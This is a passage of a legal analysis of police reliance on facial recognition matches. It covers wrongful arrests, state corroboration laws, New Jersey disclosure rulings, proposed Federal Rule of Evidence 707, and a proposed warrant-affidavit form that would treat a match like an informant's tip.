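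Her main example is Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr., a 61-year-old who sued over his arrest. According to his lawsuit, he was in California when two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut in Houston. The parent company's head of loss prevention told police that face recognition had identified Murphy. Loss prevention staff prepared the shop's manager, who then identified Murphy when police showed his picture. Murphy alleges that three inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before a lawyer proved where he had been.

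Fan's rule would have prevented Williams's arrest. Katherine Johnston picked Williams from a lineup using the same video that produced the match, so her identification would not have counted, and the police had no other evidence.

Fan takes the rule too far when she applies it to *People v. Reyes*, the New York package theft case. She calls the detective's work a "farcical end-run" around a policy against arresting people on a match alone, because he already expected to see Reyes in the video. That criticism is fair for comparing the faces again, but the tattoos that police also compared were independent of the match. If courts excluded everything police found by following up a match, police could never confirm a correct one. It would be enough for courts to exclude evidence that an innocent lookalike would also be likely to produce.

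Many states have a weaker version of Fan's rule. Jones counts thirteen states that regulate police use of face recognition, and ten where a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. The second figure may be too high, since it includes Oregon, whose law she elsewhere describes as a restriction on body camera footage. The table gives five of the laws as she reports them:

| State | Rule | Effect on an arrest like Williams's |
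|---|---|---|
| Maryland | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Police may search only for listed crimes, and a trained person must independently verify the result | Depends on whether the crime is listed and whether the lineup counts as other evidence |
| Maine | A match does not establish probable cause without other evidence, and courts exclude data obtained in breach | Depends on whether the lineup counts |
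| Kentucky | Police cannot arrest on a match alone, and a second examiner must confirm it | Depends on whether the lineup counts |
| Virginia | Police may not put a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, but a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence | The affidavit could still cite the lineup |
| Utah | A second trained employee must agree that a match is probable, or nobody reports it | Probably none, since a manager approved the match |

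A rule against relying solely on a match is therefore only as effective as its definition of other evidence. Before Maryland adopted its rule, police arrested Kimberlee Williams after detectives had compared the photographs themselves. If a court accepted that comparison as independent verification, police could arrest her in the same way today.

Virginia's law looks like the strictest, and Jones considers it unfair to the police. It could also mislead a magistrate. Suppose a Virginia detective finds a suspect through a face search, and a witness then picks him from a lineup. If the affidavit mentions only the witness, the magistrate will assume that police had some ordinary reason to put this man in the lineup. The magistrate will not know that a face search turned him up because he resembles the culprit, and so will give the witness's choice too much weight. The law bars only matches included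 to establish probable cause, so it might allow an officer to mention the match as a caution, but a careful officer would probably leave it out.

Detroit's settlement with Williams requires police to have independent evidence before they hold a lineup and before they request a warrant. Either requirement would have stopped the case against Williams, and probably the one against Porcha Woodruff. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. However, the settlement covers only one department, and the federal court can enforce it for only four years.

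The model policy for Kentucky police, Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2025), is much more detailed than the state's statute. The police chief or sheriff, or someone they designate, must approve each search. A second examiner repeats the first one's comparison. Officers check whether the person matched was in custody or dead at the time of the crime, and the agency records every search and audits its records each year. These are sensible steps, and the custody check would eliminate some wrong matches with little effort. But the policy also lists eyewitness identification as possible corroboration without warning that the witness may pick a lookalike, so a detective could have followed it and still arrested Williams.

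### Whether police obey the rules

The Washington Post's investigation found that departments have often broken rules of this kind. New York's policy has stated since 2020 that a match is only a lead and needs corroboration, but police still arrested Trevis Williams in 2025. Jones's survey covers what state laws require, not how often police obey them. Detroit's audit could at least show how one department behaved before its settlement.

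Fan notes that a good policy can even protect a city or county from lawsuits. The manual for detectives in Hennepin County, Minnesota, required independent verification of a face match, but the county's detectives used a wrong match to identify Kylese Perryman as a violent robber. He sued, and in 2023 a federal court dismissed his claims against the county. Under *Monell v. New York City Department of Social Services* (1978), a local government is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, and the detectives had broken the county's policy. Suing the detectives is also difficult, because breaking an internal rule is not enough to defeat qualified immunity.

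Fan concludes that legislatures or courts should turn these policies into law. Kentucky's model policy illustrates the case for a statute over a manual. Its opening paragraph limits the consequences of a violation to internal discipline or criminal charges, and disclaims any higher duty of care in civil lawsuits.

### What the defence can find out

Fan also wants prosecutors to tell defendants about any search that helped to identify them, disclose how the technology works, and defend its reliability at a pretrial hearing. She cites a Bronx case in which a man stole a packet of socks and showed a box cutter to a store employee who tried to stop him. Police ran a face search, texted the resulting picture to the employee, and asked, "Is this the guy?" The employee, who was the only eyewitness, said yes. Prosecutors refused to disclose anything about the software, arguing that they were relying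 on the witness and that the information was a trade secret. They then offered to reduce the charges to a misdemeanour. The defendant accepted, so no judge ordered disclosure.

New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in giving defendants this information. The first important case began with the armed robbery of a phone shop in 2019. A state analyst could not find a match and asked for better pictures. Investigators instead went to the New York police, whose search identified Francisco Arteaga. Two witnesses then picked him from six photographs. Arteaga lived in Queens and said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

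Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name, its error rates, its source code, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors handed over some of them, such as the ten leading candidates for each picture and their scores, and a judge refused to order the rest. An appeals court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), in an opinion by Judge Mawla. The court held that Arteaga needed the material to prepare his defence and that a judge could protect any trade secrets by restricting who saw them. The failed first search shows why disclosure matters, because it suggested that the picture was poor, and a jury that heard only from the two witnesses would not have known about that search.

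The second case concerns the killing of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City in June 2021. Police showed street camera footage, recorded two blocks away minutes before the shooting, to an informant who had not seen the shooting itself. The informant recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy" and supplied his Instagram username. An officer ran the man's profile picture through a face search, which returned Tybear Miles among other people. Miles ranked eighth on one list of ten, and pictures of him filled the top five places on another.

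Miles's sister and former girlfriend later identified him in footage recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting. But nobody identified him as the gunman, and a bystander had given police a note that gave a different surname for the killer. As in *State v. Tolbert*, the match could help establish a man's name but had no bearing on whether he had shot anyone.

Prosecutors appealed after the trial judge ordered them to produce the same 13 items as in *Arteaga*. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Justice Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous state supreme court in June that *Arteaga* was not a checklist for every case. Prosecutors must identify the tools and materials that police used and disclose how they used them. The court expects defendants to need at least this much in most cases. Disclosure of the source code and other trade secrets must wait until the trial court knows more about the software,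 and Miles had acknowledged that he did not yet know whether he needed them. If prosecutors show good reason to keep such material secret, a defendant must show a specific need for it. The case has gone back to the trial court, so Miles may still get the code.

Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not mention it at trial and the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. Fasciale answered that details of the search could help Miles challenge the identifications and the investigation, or suggest that somebody else was guilty. Because a search can distort everything that follows it even if the jury never hears about it, his reasoning is more convincing than the New York ruling in *Reyes*, which treated the software as a mere trigger for the investigation.

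*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes the ruling as requiring the state to disclose any use of face recognition. The requirement in the opinion is slightly weaker because it leaves room for exceptions. The ruling still matters a good deal because police use of the technology in New Jersey is otherwise largely unregulated, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

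Disclosure would not have kept Williams out of jail, because his lawyer could have asked for the candidate list only after the arrest. It might still influence later affidavits, because an officer who expects the defence to see the whole list has less reason to call the ninth candidate a "hit". Defendants also need such details to get a Franks hearing.

Finally, Fan proposes that expert witnesses explain the risks of error to juries, as some courts already allow for eyewitness evidence. This could help an innocent person who goes to trial, but prosecutors dropped the charges in all the known wrongful arrests.

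### Why Rule 707 would not reach warrants

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements for expert testimony to machine outputs offered in federal trials without an expert to explain them. Rule 702 requires enough facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt from Rule 707. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The draft would then need approval from the judiciary's committees and the Supreme Court, and Congress could block it. It could not take effect before December 2027.

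The rule would seldom affect face matches, because prosecutors normally rely on the witness or the evidence that police found afterwards and do not offer the match itself, as in *Miles*. It would have no direct effect on warrants either, because Rule 1101 exempts the issuing of arrest and search warrants from nearly all the federal rules of evidence. The exemption makes sense because the rules exclude most hearsay, so if they applied, a magistrate could not consider most informants' tips.

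This is a problem for part of Fan's argument. She believes that the law of evidence is better suited than the Fourth Amendment to dealing with inaccurate searches, and suggests that her corroboration requirement could be an evidence rule. That could work for trials, but a legislature would have to pass a statute, or a court would have to reinterpret probable cause, to change what a magistrate needs before signing a warrant.

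Rule 707 could still help magistrates indirectly. If vendors had to prove in some trials that their programs worked on poor-quality images, police could cite the same tests in affidavits.

### An affidavit for a machine informant

The rules for informants already suggest what an officer should tell a magistrate about a match. In the table below, the source and its record concern veracity, the next four items concern basis of knowledge, and the last three concern corroboration. The right-hand column shows what Detective Bussa could have written about Williams if he had asked the state police a few questions.

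| Item | What the officer would state | Williams's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the search, with what program, and any interest they had in the result | A state police examiner with no known interest, using two commercial programs |
| Record | How often this program and its examiners pick the wrong person from similar pictures | Not known |
| Picture | Whom it shows, how that person is connected with the crime, and how clear it is | The thief in the shop; poor quality, with a cap hiding his forehead |
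| Search | The gallery, the threshold and every search made | 49 million pictures; apparently no threshold; an FBI search as well |
| Result | How many candidates each search returned, and the suspect's rank | Ninth of 243 with one program; not returned by the other or by the FBI |
| Choice | Who chose the suspect, and why | The examiner, because of resemblances such as the tip of his nose |
| Independent support | Evidence that an innocent lookalike would be unlikely to produce | None |
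| Other support | Evidence that depends on the face, and what each witness had seen | A lineup choice by someone who had seen only the video |
| Contrary evidence | Anything that points away from the suspect | The program that found his expired licence photo missed his current one |

A magistrate who read that column would have had little difficulty refusing the warrant. The word "none" would probably have been enough.

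The officer would have to write "not known" for any item police could not answer, rather than omit it, so the magistrate would see which questions nobody had asked.

The form would also have helped in cases with other weaknesses. In Angela Lipps's case, it would have shown that the picture came from a fake identity card. In Jason Killinger's case, it would have identified the source as a casino that had banned the man it was looking for. In Woodruff's case, it would have listed as contrary evidence that two men had given the woman's name as Trinidad.

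Courts probably could not impose this form under the federal Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected rigid tests for informants in *Gates* and a fixed checklist for drug dogs in *Florida v. Harris*. But a legislature could require the form, and a magistrate can already decline to sign a warrant until the officer answers these questions. In Virginia, the legislature would first have to make clear that officers may describe a match in an affidavit.

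### Cost, delay, secrecy and busy judges

Most of the form would cost little to complete. The examiner has the details of the search, and Kentucky's model policy already requires agencies to keep the pictures and the information behind each match. Measuring how often the whole system picks the wrong person would cost more, but one set of tests could serve every affidavit until the program or the procedure changed. A department would need to pay for tests only if it wanted a magistrate to give the match itself much weight. A small department that could not afford them could write "not known" and rely on its other evidence.

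The delay a proposal causes depends on which step it holds up. Requiring a warrant before a face search makes police wait before they have even a lead, which could matter a great deal after a kidnapping. If they instead need corroboration before an arrest, they can search at once and then check the result. Police had plenty of time to do this in Williams's case, where ten months passed between the search and the arrest. Delay is a more serious objection when a suspect may kill again, but police can watch the suspect while they look for other evidence, as Cleveland detectives did before they searched Qeyeon Tolbert's apartment.

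The association of New Jersey police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), objected in *Miles* to disclosing source code and other proprietary information about software that had played only a minimal role in the case. The objection has some force for source code, which would seldom help a magistrate, but none for the form, because a program's error rate, the size of a gallery and a suspect's rank do not reveal how the program works. When a defendant needs the code, a judge can limit who sees it. Fan cites a federal judge in New York who ordered disclosure of a DNA program's code on those terms and later let journalists publish it.

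The hardest objection to answer is that judges have little time. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied more than 33,000 reviews of electronic warrant applications in Utah for the Harvard Law Review in 2025. The median review took about three minutes, and judges approved roughly one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it. They eventually approved about 98 per cent of applications. These figures do not prove that judges were careless, since some applications are short and routine, and officers may avoid submitting weak ones. But a judge who spends three minutes on an affidavit is unlikely to work out for herself that a lineup depended on a face match.

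Long explanations of face recognition would make this worse, and officers would soon paste the same paragraphs into every affidavit. The form's entries for Williams take less than a minute to read. A judge in a hurry might still sign, so the form would work best with a rule like Detroit's, under which an officer with no independent evidence cannot apply for a warrant.

An affidavit should give a similarity score only if it also gives how often the program scores a stranger that high in a search of the same size. This would protect magistrates from numbers that look more meaningful than they are, such as the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case. Magistrates would not need to understand how the program compares faces, just as they do not need to know how a dog smells drugs.
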